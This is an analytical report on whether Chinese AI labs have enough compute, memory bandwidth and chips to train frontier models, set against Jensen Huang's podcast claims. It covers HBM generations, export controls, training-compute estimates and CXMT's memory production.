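# Do Chinese AI labs already have enough compute for frontier models? The high-bandwidth memory gap and whether it matters

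## What was claimed, and the parts of an AI chip it concerns

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, argues that China already has the computing hardware to train AI models as capable as the best American ones. The United States has tried for four years to keep that hardware out of China, so a good deal of policy depends on whether he is right. He made the argument on 15 April 2026 in *Jensen Huang*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in which Patel pressed him on China for more than half an hour.

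Patel said at the start that he had not made up his mind about selling chips to China and liked to play devil's advocate. He cited Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American lab Anthropic had announced days earlier and was withholding from the public because it was good at finding security flaws in software. He asked whether it would threaten American security if Chinese labs had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies of it. Huang answered that Anthropic had trained Mythos on "a fairly mundane amount" of fairly ordinary capacity, and that such capacity was "abundantly available in China".

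Patel replied that some estimates put the compute China can produce at a tenth of America's (compute is the arithmetic capacity available for training and running AI models). He granted that Chinese labs could eventually build something like Mythos, but he worried about who would get there first and how many copies each side could then run. Huang thought this argument held only if China had no compute at all. "They have plenty of compute already," he said, and for building the kind of model Patel feared, "they've already reached that threshold and beyond".

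Patel then began to ask how many chips China's manufacturers could make and how much memory they could get, and Huang interrupted: "They have plenty of logic, and they have plenty of HBM2 memory." HBM2 is an old generation of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Patel replied that the speed of this memory often limits training and running a model. He did not have the figures with him, but thought the gap between HBM2 and the newest memory could be "almost an order of magnitude" (nearly tenfold). Huang answered that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, "is a networking company" and could "gang them together", joining many slower chips into one large machine. When Patel put Huawei's 910C chip at between a third and a half of Nvidia's H200, Huang similarly replied that Chinese companies use twice as many.

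In the same conversation, while defending his record as an American businessman, Huang said that the United States has "100x more" compute than anywhere else in the world. Taken literally, that would leave China with about one per cent of the American total, far less than the tenth that Patel had suggested and Huang had resisted. It may have been a figure of speech, and the two numbers do not quite measure the same thing, since Patel was talking about what China can produce and Huang about what America has. But the remark does make clear that Huang was claiming China has enough compute, not that it has as much as the United States.

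Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang repeated the claim in May 2026, saying that China has "all the chips they need" and therefore does not need Nvidia's, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. His written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), is more guarded. He argues that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology and that America should get the best chips first and in the largest numbers, but he does not estimate China's own supply.

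### Who gains from the answer

Huang sells the chips in dispute. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he complained on a 2025 earnings call that a Chinese AI market worth $50 billion was "effectively closed to U.S. industry". ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, a critical commentary on the interview, goes through the AI industry layer by layer and concludes that only Nvidia and its rival AMD gain commercially from exporting AI chips to China. The claim that China has enough chips helps the case for selling it more, because selling to a well-supplied country looks harmless.

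Patel asked why Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips if Huawei's will do. Huang replied that people without a better choice take the only one they have, and that Nvidia's chips are better mainly because they are easier to program. His position is coherent, but by taking it he concedes that the chips China makes for itself are second best.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of export controls among the heads of American labs. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that he thinks the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, because it competes with Chinese labs and a shortage of chips in China slows them down. Huang complained to Patel that the policy sacrifices a whole market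 "all for the benefit of one company". The two sides disagree mostly about quantities (how many chips, how much memory, how fast), which people with no stake in either business can estimate.

### Inside the package

The word "chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package that goes into a server. An AI chip in the second sense contains several dies of two kinds, logic and memory. The logic die does the arithmetic, and its speed is measured in operations on decimal numbers per second (FLOP/s). The memory dies hold the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and the data the logic die is working on.

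That memory is usually HBM. Manufacturers make it by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and running electrical connections vertically through them. An "8-high" stack has eight DRAM dies. The stacks sit next to the logic die on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, this arrangement allows thousands of very short wires to run between memory and logic, carrying far more data than the connections on a circuit board could. Stacking also fits more memory into the same footprint. A single logic die cannot grow much beyond 850 square millimetres, so designers now put several in a package. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

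A manufacturer therefore needs both logic dies and HBM to finish a chip of this design, and whichever is scarcer limits how many it can make. A company that runs out of HBM can't use its remaining logic dies unless it redesigns the chip around another kind of memory.

A memory's capacity is how much data it holds, in gigabytes, and its bandwidth is how much data it can pass to and from the logic die each second, in terabytes per second (TB/s). According to Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 910C and newer 950PR both hold 128 GB, but the 910C moves 3.2 TB/s and the 950PR only 1.6. Reading the entire memory once takes about 40 milliseconds on the 910C and 80 on the 950PR. A job that has to read all of it repeatedly therefore runs twice as fast on the older chip, however fast the newer one does arithmetic. Epoch AI thinks bandwidth likely fell because Huawei built the 950PR around a cheaper and more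 plentiful kind of memory than HBM.

Huang and Patel were partly addressing different questions. Huang's "plenty of HBM2" was about how much memory China has, while Patel's reply was about how fast it is. Both could be right, but China's memory could also be too scarce as well as too slow.

The logic die has its own generation, called the process node. Labels such as "7 nm" and "3 nm" began as measurements but are now names for successive manufacturing processes, each packing transistors more tightly than the last. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's manufacturer, the Taiwanese company TSMC, fits roughly 224 million transistors into a square millimetre with the 3 nm-class process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, fits 113 million with its best process in mass production, which is 7 nm-class. A Chinese logic die therefore has about half as many transistors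 as a TSMC die of the same size. The densest processes depend on lithography equipment that prints with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which China cannot buy. SMIC uses the previous kind of equipment, which needs extra passes to print finer patterns, and those passes slow production and add cost.

A designer who cannot get denser transistors can use more silicon instead, through larger dies or more dies per package. Larger dies lower the yield, which is the share of dies that work, because manufacturing defects fall roughly evenly across a silicon wafer and a larger die is more likely to contain one.

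### What joining chips together does

Huang's "gang them together" describes what the whole industry does. Companies train every frontier model, meaning a model at or near the best capability of its time, on many chips connected by fast links. When the links are fast enough for a group of chips to work closely as one machine, the group is called a scale-up system. Nvidia's NVL72, the example Huang gave, joins 72 Nvidia chips in one rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, and Epoch AI considers this kind of scale arguably the area where Huawei is most competitive with Nvidia.

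Splitting a model across several chips might help with slow memory because each chip has its own memory and its own connection to it. If a model is split evenly among eight chips that each read 1.6 TB/s, together they read 12.8 TB/s. But each chip then holds only part of the model, so the chips have to send one another intermediate results over links that are slower than the connection between a logic die and its own memory. Chips do no arithmetic while they wait for data, so utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that a real job achieves, tends to fall as the group grows. This matters more when it takes more chips to match a rival's machine.

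### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving users

Whether slow memory reduces a chip's performance depends on what the chip is doing, and a language model requires quite different kinds of work at different stages.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. All the text exists in advance, so the chips can process many tokens at once. The logic die uses each weight it fetches from memory for all of those tokens, so it does a lot of arithmetic per byte fetched.

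Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a grader or an automatic check scores them, and the training process adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Much of the work is generating the attempts, which the model does one token at a time because each token depends on those before it.

Once trained, the model serves users in two stages. In prefill, it processes the user's whole request at once, which resembles pretraining in that the chip does a lot of arithmetic per byte read from memory. In decode, it generates the answer token by token, and for each token the chip must read the weights and the stored context of the conversation from memory again. Chips can share some of these reads by answering many users together, but decode still depends on memory bandwidth much more than prefill does.

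Huawei has designed its products around this split. Epoch AI describes the 950PR, which has slower memory, as a chip for prefill, while Huawei reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which has the same logic die and a memory bandwidth of 4 TB/s. Patel was talking about all of these jobs together when he said bandwidth is often the bottleneck "in training and doing inference" (running a model). They need to be considered separately, because a lab with slow memory might pretrain a model without much difficulty and then struggle to run it for millions of people or put it through a long course of RL. The cost of running a model also affects the danger Patel described, since he thought a million automated hackers would be far worse than a thousand.

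### The export controls in outline

The American restrictions come mostly from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced the first set on 7 October 2022, aimed at China's ability to buy and make high-end chips. On 2 December 2024 the government extended the controls to HBM, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. BIS loosened the controls in January 2026, when it began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia announced in November that it was no longer shipping the H200 to China. The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers remote access. It requires a licence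 for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

### Six premises

Huang made his argument quickly and out of order. It rests on six premises that evidence can support or undermine.

1. China has enough logic chips. Huang's evidence was that Huawei had just had the best year in its history and had shipped "millions" of chips, and that China makes 60 per cent or more of the world's "mainstream" chips. The last figure is mostly about older kinds of chip. What needs counting is working logic dies for AI, whether SMIC made them or Huawei obtained them abroad.

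2. China has enough HBM. Huang simply asserted this, and he named HBM2 in particular. The supply includes foreign stacks that Huawei stockpiled before the 2024 controls, foreign stacks that smugglers have brought in since, and whatever Chinese memory makers can now produce.

3. Joining many chips makes up for slow memory. Huang pointed to Nvidia's own NVL72 and to Huawei's skill in networking, including its work on optical links between chips.

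4. Cheap energy makes up for inefficient chips. China has data centres standing "completely empty, fully powered", he said, so why not use four or ten times as many chips? Performance per watt matters to American companies because they are short of electricity. With abundant power, in his view, 7 nm chips are "plenty good".

5. Better algorithms make up for weaker hardware. Huang put the improvement from chip manufacturing at about 25 per cent a year and said that good computer science can deliver tenfold gains. He mentioned mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, and held that China's large population of AI researchers is its real advantage.

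6. China has already passed the threshold. This is the conclusion the other premises are there to support, and it assumes that a threshold exists. Patel denied that. He thought any additional compute helps, because a lab with more of it can train a better model.

These premises depend on one another more than Huang acknowledged. Cheap electricity can make up for inefficient chips only while there are spare chips to plug in, and joining four or ten chips where an American lab would use one also takes spare chips. A shortage of logic dies or HBM would therefore weaken the arguments about energy and networking as well as those about supply. Algorithms are different, because a better method lets a lab do more with whatever hardware it has. But it narrows the gap with American labs only if they can't use the same method, and Huang himself stressed how much of China's AI work is open for anyone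 to copy. ChinaTalk also objects that finding better algorithms takes compute, since researchers have to run experiments to learn which ideas work.

This report first sets the threshold, because "plenty" means nothing without an amount to compare it with. It then turns to memory, the part of the claim that Patel attacked, starting with how far Chinese HBM lags behind the best in speed. Next it counts the AI chips China can build, which tests the premises about logic and HBM together. It then examines how much the slower memory reduces performance in each kind of work, and whether more chips and more electricity can make up the loss. Finally, it checks those calculations against models that labs have trained on Chinese chips.

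In his sum, Huang says little about a large source of compute, the Nvidia chips that Chinese labs use in China or rent in other countries. Any total that omits these chips will be too low. They must be counted before the hardware can be compared with the models Chinese labs have released and with what the labs' leaders say about shortages. If better algorithms are helping, that comparison should also show stronger results than the chips alone would predict.

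## Deciding how much compute counts as enough

A Chinese lab might have enough compute to match Mythos Preview a year after Anthropic trained it, but not enough to have matched it in the same month or to run the model for everyone who wants it. There are therefore at least four tests of "enough." A lab passes the capability test if it can eventually train one model of a given ability, and the timing test if it can do so at about the same time as the leaders. It passes the research test if it has enough compute for the experiments it runs to find new methods, and the serving test if it can run the finished model for millions of users or as millions of automated agents.

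Huang relied on the capability test when he cited Mythos to argue that China already had enough compute. He made no such claim about timing, and said of the United States, "We should always be first and we should always have more." Patel cared most about timing and serving. He valued the weeks when Anthropic held Mythos back so American companies could patch their software. He also touched on research when he said that China's many good AI researchers need compute to be productive.

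### Thresholds and margins

In Huang's view, compute beyond a certain amount makes little difference to the danger in question. This is reasonable for a single, well-defined ability. If a lab can already train a model that finds serious flaws in web browsers, refusing to sell the lab more chips will not take that ability away.

Patel, by contrast, thinks any additional compute helps, whether it goes toward a better model or more copies of one. He also argued that Huang's point about energy supports the opposite conclusion, because if China has powered data centres waiting for chips, every chip it receives adds to its compute. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk similarly thinks armies and everyone else will always find uses for more compute. He expects demand to keep rising because compute makes its users more productive.

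In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) looks at prices instead. He asks why companies pay Nvidia so much, and why China would need Nvidia at all, if wiring together cheap old chips works just as well. Huang's point about electricity explains why American buyers, who are short of power, would pay more. It doesn't explain why Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's chips, since Huang himself says they have plenty of power. Smith also notes Huang's remark that Chinese researchers invent clever algorithms "because they're limited in compute", which is hard to reconcile with their having plenty of it. Still, high prices show only that faster chips are worth having, and a lab might be able to train a frontier model on slower ones at greater cost.

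Patel's position also depends on how much more compute a lab has, since a little more might help only a little. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. It measured each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, and found that each doubling of training compute multiplied that length by about the same factor. If that pattern holds, a lab would gain very little from 10 per cent more chips but a great deal from ten times as many.

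The capability test has a threshold that can be quantified. The timing test also has one, but it rises every year. Serving has no threshold, because twice as many chips can run about twice as many copies of a model.

### How many chips one training run takes

The compute that goes into a training run is the product of four quantities:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

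Suppose a lab wants to do 10^27 operations in 100 days at 35 per cent utilisation. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so its chips must sustain about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Since that is 35 per cent of their peak, their combined peak must be about 3.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Huawei's Ascend 910C peaks at about 0.78 PFLOP/s (a PFLOP/s is 10^15 operations a second) with 16-bit numbers, so the lab needs about 420,000 of them. With 8-bit numbers, it needs about 330,000 of the newer Ascend 950, which peaks at 1 PFLOP/s, or about 165,000 of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that peaks at about 2 PFLOP/s.

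The number format matters because shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, assumes in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that even the largest models now use 8-bit numbers in pretraining. A lab that has to use 16-bit numbers misses out on the faster processing.

The answer moves in inverse proportion to both utilisation and duration. For 10^27 FLOP, the number of 910Cs comes out as follows.

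| Utilisation | 60 days | 100 days | 180 days | 270 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 990,000 | 590,000 | 330,000 | 220,000 |
| 35% | 710,000 | 420,000 | 240,000 | 160,000 |
| 45% | 550,000 | 330,000 | 180,000 | 120,000 |

A lab can thus manage with far fewer chips if it trains for longer, up to a point. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, but it sees economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months. A lab that takes nine months instead of 100 days needs less than half as many chips but finishes nearly six months later. This delay hardly matters for the capability test, but it could decide the result of the timing test.

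The formula multiplies the number of chips by their speed, and one step in Huang's case is weak because it considers only the number. He told Patel that Huawei's millions of chips were "way more than Anthropic has", but one of Nvidia's current Blackwell chips does about five times as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as an Ascend 950.

### What the 2026 models needed

For this year's largest models, 10^27 FLOP is a reasonable round number, although most of the evidence is indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the largest training runs up to 2025 probably used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that training compute for such models was growing about fivefold a year. For 2026 models, Nesov assumes three months of pretraining at 40 per cent utilisation on 200,000 H100s, or on 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, which gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. He thinks Mythos 5, the successor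 to Mythos Preview, is probably a model of this size.

OpenAI has disclosed more about GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. It trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, its largest run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Huang identified the hardware as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports. At 5 PFLOP/s each and 35 per cent utilisation, 100,000 such chips would do 1.5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. The companies gave the chip count, but the duration and utilisation are assumptions.

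Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated that Mythos Preview, which Huang called mundane, took around 10^27 FLOP, judging by Anthropic's overall supply of compute. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes him and adds that this is roughly what the long-run trend would predict for a new frontier model. Nesov called the same figure reasonable in a comment on *My picture of the present in AI*. These estimates agree partly because they are based on the same thing, the chips Anthropic could have used, so they don't confirm one another.

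Anthropic has since published a much lower number for most of its models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reported on LessWrong on 5 December that most of Anthropic's frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning and other later training, and that many used considerably less. Nesov replied that the statement covers only "most" of the Claude models released this year, so Mythos and Fable, its general-release counterpart, could be exceptions. But he also noted that some of the models within the limit had advanced the frontier when they came out.

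The next table converts these estimates into Huawei chips, again for 100 days at 35 per cent utilisation.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Anthropic's upper figure for most 2026 Claude models | 42,000 | 33,000 |
| 10^27 | Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos Preview | 420,000 | 330,000 |
| 1.3 × 10^27 | Nesov's estimate for the largest 2026 models | 550,000 | 430,000 |
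| 1.5 × 10^27 | GPT-6 Astra, if it ran for 100 days | 640,000 | 500,000 |
| 6 × 10^27 | Nesov's projection for 2027 | 2.5 million | 2.0 million |
| 2 × 10^28 | Nesov's projection for 2028 | 8.5 million | 6.6 million |

Huang was probably right about the kind of hardware, since nothing in the estimates requires the newest chips and Anthropic could have trained a model of this size on H100s. Calling the amount of compute "mundane" is fair by American standards if the figure is 10^27. Nesov's assumed cluster draws about 300 megawatts, while each leading lab had one to two gigawatts in total at the end of 2025. A lab using Huawei's chips would need about half a million of them for the same run. If Mythos took closer to 10^26, about 40,000 would be enough, and the capability test would be much easier to pass. Anthropic has not given a figure for Mythos, but 10^27 remains the better guess because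 the company said only that most of its models fell below the lower number, and leaks described Mythos as belonging to a new, larger tier.

The amount of compute that counts as enough has also risen since Huang spoke in April. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI already plans to use 400,000 GPUs for Astra's successor. If those are Blackwells too, matching their peak speed would take about two million Ascend 950s.

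### The compute a lab needs besides the final run

The formula covers one successful run, but labs use most of their compute for other things. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably used more to develop GPT-5 once experiments are counted. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Chinese labs also need compute for experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two of the smaller Chinese labs, use much more compute for experiments than for final runs.

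Nesov's figures imply that a company with one to two gigawatts in total, including a 300-megawatt training cluster, has roughly three to seven times the compute of its largest run. To match the company's total peak speed, a Chinese lab would need between 1.3 and 2.7 million Ascend 950s, compared with about 400,000 for the run alone. American spending has also kept growing. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

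National totals support the same conclusion. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. That is a ratio of about seven to one, much closer to Patel's tenfold gap than to Huang's "100x". Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI alone was using 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but OpenAI seems to have been using about as large a share as all of China's labs, cloud companies and other users combined.

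The price of running a model that reaches a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen by about five to ten times a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025), which attributes roughly threefold of this to better algorithms. Better hardware accounts for part of the rest, which puts labs with older chips at a further disadvantage. Epoch AI finds that in the year to November 2026 the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, while its raw compute grew only 2.6 times. Newer chips have improved more at serving models than at arithmetic, so comparing chips by FLOP/s understates how far the older ones lag at serving.

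### How far algorithms close the gap

Huang's best reply to all these numbers is that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability keeps falling. Researchers use the speed of that fall to measure algorithmic progress, but their estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six times a year, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates about 3.5, and *The Closing Window* (2026) collects published figures from 3 to 60. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

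This spread arises partly because many studies fit a trend to a handful of models whose training compute is only estimated, and because labs can tune a model to do well on the benchmarks. Epoch AI also thinks much of what people call algorithmic progress is better training data. But some of the improvement is clear. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does far better on a standard test of general knowledge, which implies a gain of two to five times a year.

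The rate may be faster for followers. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracked how quickly the least compute used to reach each level of capability fell over time. One way of averaging the results gives a sixtyfold drop per year, which would halve the compute needed to match an existing model about every two months.

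Suppose a lab's compute stays at a tenth of what a leader used for some model. If the compute needed to match that model falls threefold a year, the lab can match it after about two years. At tenfold a year it takes one year, and at sixtyfold about seven months. So Huang is very likely right about the capability test if no date is set, because almost any well-equipped lab will eventually have enough compute to match today's frontier models.

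The leading American labs can use the same methods on more chips. If their hardware grows fivefold a year while their methods improve threefold, they can do the equivalent of fifteen times as much training each year as the year before. Huang's argument therefore requires algorithms that help Chinese labs more than American ones.

Copying stronger models is one possible way to get by with less compute. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, released its R1 reasoning model within months of OpenAI's o1 and came close to it on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and, much more speculatively, that o1 took ten times that. Labs can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Copying can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but the reduction varies.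 When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion weights, the score on a hard mathematics test fell only from 79.8 to 72.6 per cent, but with 1.5 billion weights it fell to 28.9 per cent. A lab that relies on distillation also has to wait for the leader to release its model, and the leader may keep its best one private, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

The other candidate is inventing better methods, which probably favors whoever has more compute, because some innovations save more compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traced most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes of this kind: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. In its experiments, the transformer's advantage over the older design grew from 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP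 to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. These runs were tiny, though, and the conclusion about larger ones depends on extrapolating the trend by about five orders of magnitude.

Some evidence also supports ChinaTalk's objection that finding better algorithms takes compute. A University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and ran small tests for Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. The team found that the largest advances had needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers could not simply have scaled them up from small versions. If that is right, a chip shortage slows the algorithmic research that Huang expects to make up for it.

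Epoch AI concludes that labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the whole difference, though it does not rule out a breakthrough. It expects distillation to make the gap several times smaller, but expects copying or invention to give these labs little net advantage.

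## Measuring how far behind Chinese memory is

Patel guessed that the newest memory was almost ten times as fast as HBM2, which is about right for a single stack. The gap between finished chips is smaller because Huawei's Ascend 910C uses a newer generation of memory than the one Huang named.

### One stack

A stack of HBM passes data through a fixed number of connections, called pins, and each pin carries so many gigabits a second. The stack's bandwidth is the number of pins times the speed of each, divided by eight because a byte is eight bits. HBM2, whose specification Shilov (2016) set out in *JEDEC Publishes HBM2 Specification as Samsung Begins Mass Production of Chips*, has 1,024 pins that run at up to 2 Gb/s:

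1,024 pins × 2 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 256 GB/s

JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, published the one for HBM4 in April 2025. It doubles the number of pins and makes each four times as fast:

2,048 pins × 8 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 2,048 GB/s, or about 2 TB/s

| Generation | Pins per stack | Speed per pin (Gb/s) | Bandwidth per stack | First volume use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 1,024 | 2.0 | 256 GB/s | 2016 |
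| HBM2E | 1,024 | 3.2–3.6 | 410–460 GB/s | 2020 |
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 GB/s | 2022 |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 8.0–9.6 | 1.0–1.2 TB/s | 2024 |
| HBM4 (standard) | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2.0 TB/s | 2026 |
| HBM4 (Samsung) | 2,048 | 11.7 | 3.0 TB/s | 2026 |

Manufacturers often exceed the standard. Samsung (2026) announced in February that it had begun mass production of HBM4 at 11.7 Gb/s per pin, which works out to 3.0 TB/s per stack. The 3.3 TB/s maximum it advertises requires 13 Gb/s per pin.

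A stack of HBM4 is therefore eight times as fast as one of HBM2 at the standard's speed, and nearly twelve times as fast at Samsung's. Nvidia's Rubin falls in between, with eight stacks that provide 22 TB/s, or 2.75 TB/s each, about 11 times as fast as HBM2. So Patel's estimate is a good one. But HBM4 had only just entered production when he spoke, and American labs were using chips with HBM3E, which is four to five times as fast as HBM2.

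### Whole chips

A designer can make up for slow stacks by using more of them, so the comparison changes when it moves from stacks to chips.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth (TB/s) | B300 is faster by | Rubin is faster by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Huawei's own brand, probably not HBM | 1.6 | 5× | 14× |
| Ascend 910C | 8 stacks of HBM2E | 3.2 | 2.5× | 7× |
| Nvidia H100 | 5 stacks of HBM3 | 3.35 | 2.4× | 6.6× |
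| Ascend 950DT | Huawei's own brand | 4 | 2× | 5.5× |
| Nvidia B300 | 8 stacks of HBM3E | 8 | – | 2.75× |
| Nvidia Rubin | 8 stacks of HBM4 | 22 | – | – |

The 910C, the B300 and Rubin all have eight stacks, so their differences in memory bandwidth come entirely from the speed of each stack. The 910C's stacks each move 400 GB/s, which is the speed of HBM2E. With HBM2, the same eight stacks would reach only about 2 TB/s, and Rubin would be almost 11 times as fast instead of 7 times. The low end of the range, 2.5 times, comes from comparing the 910C with the B300, whose HBM3E is much slower than Rubin's HBM4.

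The 910C almost equals the H100 in memory bandwidth, but it uses eight stacks of HBM to the H100's five. The extra stacks also give it more capacity, 128 GB against 80 GB, but they use up HBM, which Huawei is short of. The H200, which Patel used for comparison, moves 4.8 TB/s. The 910C has two-thirds of that bandwidth, somewhat better than the third to a half that Patel gave for the chip as a whole.

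The 950PR went into mass production early in 2026, a year after the 910C, yet it has less memory bandwidth than eight stacks of HBM2, a memory generation from 2016, would provide. The 950DT has more bandwidth than the H100 but half as much as a B300.

Huawei compares better when price is taken into account. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, both provide 0.2 GB/s of bandwidth per dollar, though the B300 provides more than three times as much arithmetic per dollar. The $20,000 is a guess, however, and Huawei's prices are rising. According to *China’s CXMT will make AI memory despite yields as low as 20%* (Popa, 2026), Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 per cent from September as memory costs rose.

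### The memory Huang named

The 910C's 128 GB of memory rules out HBM2. In the original specification, an HBM2 stack holds at most 8 GB, so eight would hold only 64 GB. Eight 16 GB stacks of HBM2E hold exactly 128 GB. Wang's *Mapping China's HBM Advances* also counts eight HBM2E stacks in the 910C and four in the older 910B, mostly from Samsung. According to Epoch AI, the foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 controls was also mostly HBM2E.

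Some Chinese chips do use HBM2. Shanghai-based Enflame put two stacks of it in a chip released in 2021, and Wang thinks several smaller designers still use a mixture of HBM2 and HBM2E from South Korea. Huang may also have been using "HBM2" loosely for the whole family. In that sense, his remark describes the foreign stock reasonably well, but not what Chinese factories are now trying to make.

### CXMT's progress

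ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, has about 10 per cent of the world's DRAM revenue but hardly any presence in HBM. According to market shares cited by Popa, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron took essentially all of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

According to reports from the second half of 2024, CXMT was starting mass production of HBM2, more than eight years after Samsung. The company then skipped HBM2E. Wang's explanation is that most Chinese AI chips already had foreign HBM2E, so CXMT would have found few buyers by the time its own version was ready.

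Forecasts of what would come next were too optimistic. In January 2024 SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, thought CXMT could ship HBM3E by the middle of 2025. In April 2025 Wang more cautiously expected mass production of HBM3 in the first half of 2026, with HBM3E planned for 2027. Even the HBM3 date seems to have slipped, since Downing reported in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, on 25 November 2026, that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing HBM in volume. That also fits poorly with what Huang said, because it suggests that the HBM2 line that started in 2024 never grew into a large supply. If China had plenty of HBM2 or HBM2E in April, most of it was foreign.

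HBM3E, however, has arrived slightly ahead of the 2027 plan, at least in small amounts. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has begun making it in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes this stage as risk production, which means running trial wafers before the process is fully qualified, and gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production. At the end of October, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers, and one of the two people expected limited production within two months. These accounts may differ only in what they count as production.

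The same two people gave Reuters the most informative numbers so far, which Popa relays. Only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E meets specifications, compared with around 70 per cent at SK Hynix. At those rates, SK Hynix has to start about 140 parts to get 100 good ones, while CXMT has to start between 330 and 500. CXMT's HBM3E will therefore probably cost more than comparable foreign memory. Its customers may accept the higher price, because HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost them several times the normal price.

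One of the sources also said that in tests CXMT's HBM3E performed closer to SK Hynix's HBM3. That would put a stack at around 0.8 TB/s, below the 1.0 to 1.2 TB/s expected of HBM3E. This is still twice the speed of the stacks in the 910C, and a chip with eight CXMT stacks could reach about 6.5 TB/s. The yield may also improve, since new processes commonly start with low yields and CXMT has already sent customers an updated design intended to raise them. But all of this relies on two unnamed people, and CXMT says very little in public.

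### Huawei's own-brand memory

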